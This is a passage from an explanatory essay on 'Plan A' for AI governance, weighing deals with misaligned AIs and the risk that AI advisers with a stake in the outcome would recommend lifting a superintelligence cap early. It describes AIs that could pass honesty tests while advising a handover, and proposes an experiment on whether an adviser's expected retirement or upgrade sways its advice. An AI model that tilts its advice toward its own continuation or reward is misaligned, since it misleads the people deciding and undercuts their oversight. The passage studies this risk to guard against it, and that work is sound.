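Plan A might deliberately give some AIs a stake in the outcome. It suggests making deals with misaligned AIs in 2035 as a third line of defence. The reviewer who largely endorses the plan wonders why those AIs would keep their word. If an AI were to be rewarded only after superintelligence arrived, it would also have a reason to recommend ending the cap early.

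Lie detectors would catch only some of these problems. The same reviewer worries about AIs that mistakenly believe they are aligned with people. Such an AI could sincerely advise a handover, pass every honesty test, and still be wrong about what it would do with the power.

Human advisers have conflicts of interest as well, and often deal with them by stepping aside for a colleague. That works less well if all the advisers are similar AIs with similar interests. Bengio's Scientist AI might help, because it is designed to have no preference about what people decide. People could also use general AI advisers to gather evidence and criticise arguments, without asking them for a final recommendation.

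Researchers could test whether an AI advisor's stake in the decision affects its advice by adapting the experiment on OpenAI's o3. They would train one copy of the advisor to believe that superintelligence would lead to its retirement, and another to believe it would lead to an upgrade. Both copies would then advise on whether to lift the cap, based on the same evidence. If their recommendations differed, people would know that the advisor's prospects were affecting its advice. If the recommendations matched, the advisor might still share a bias with its developer, so people would need to compare it with advisors from other companies.
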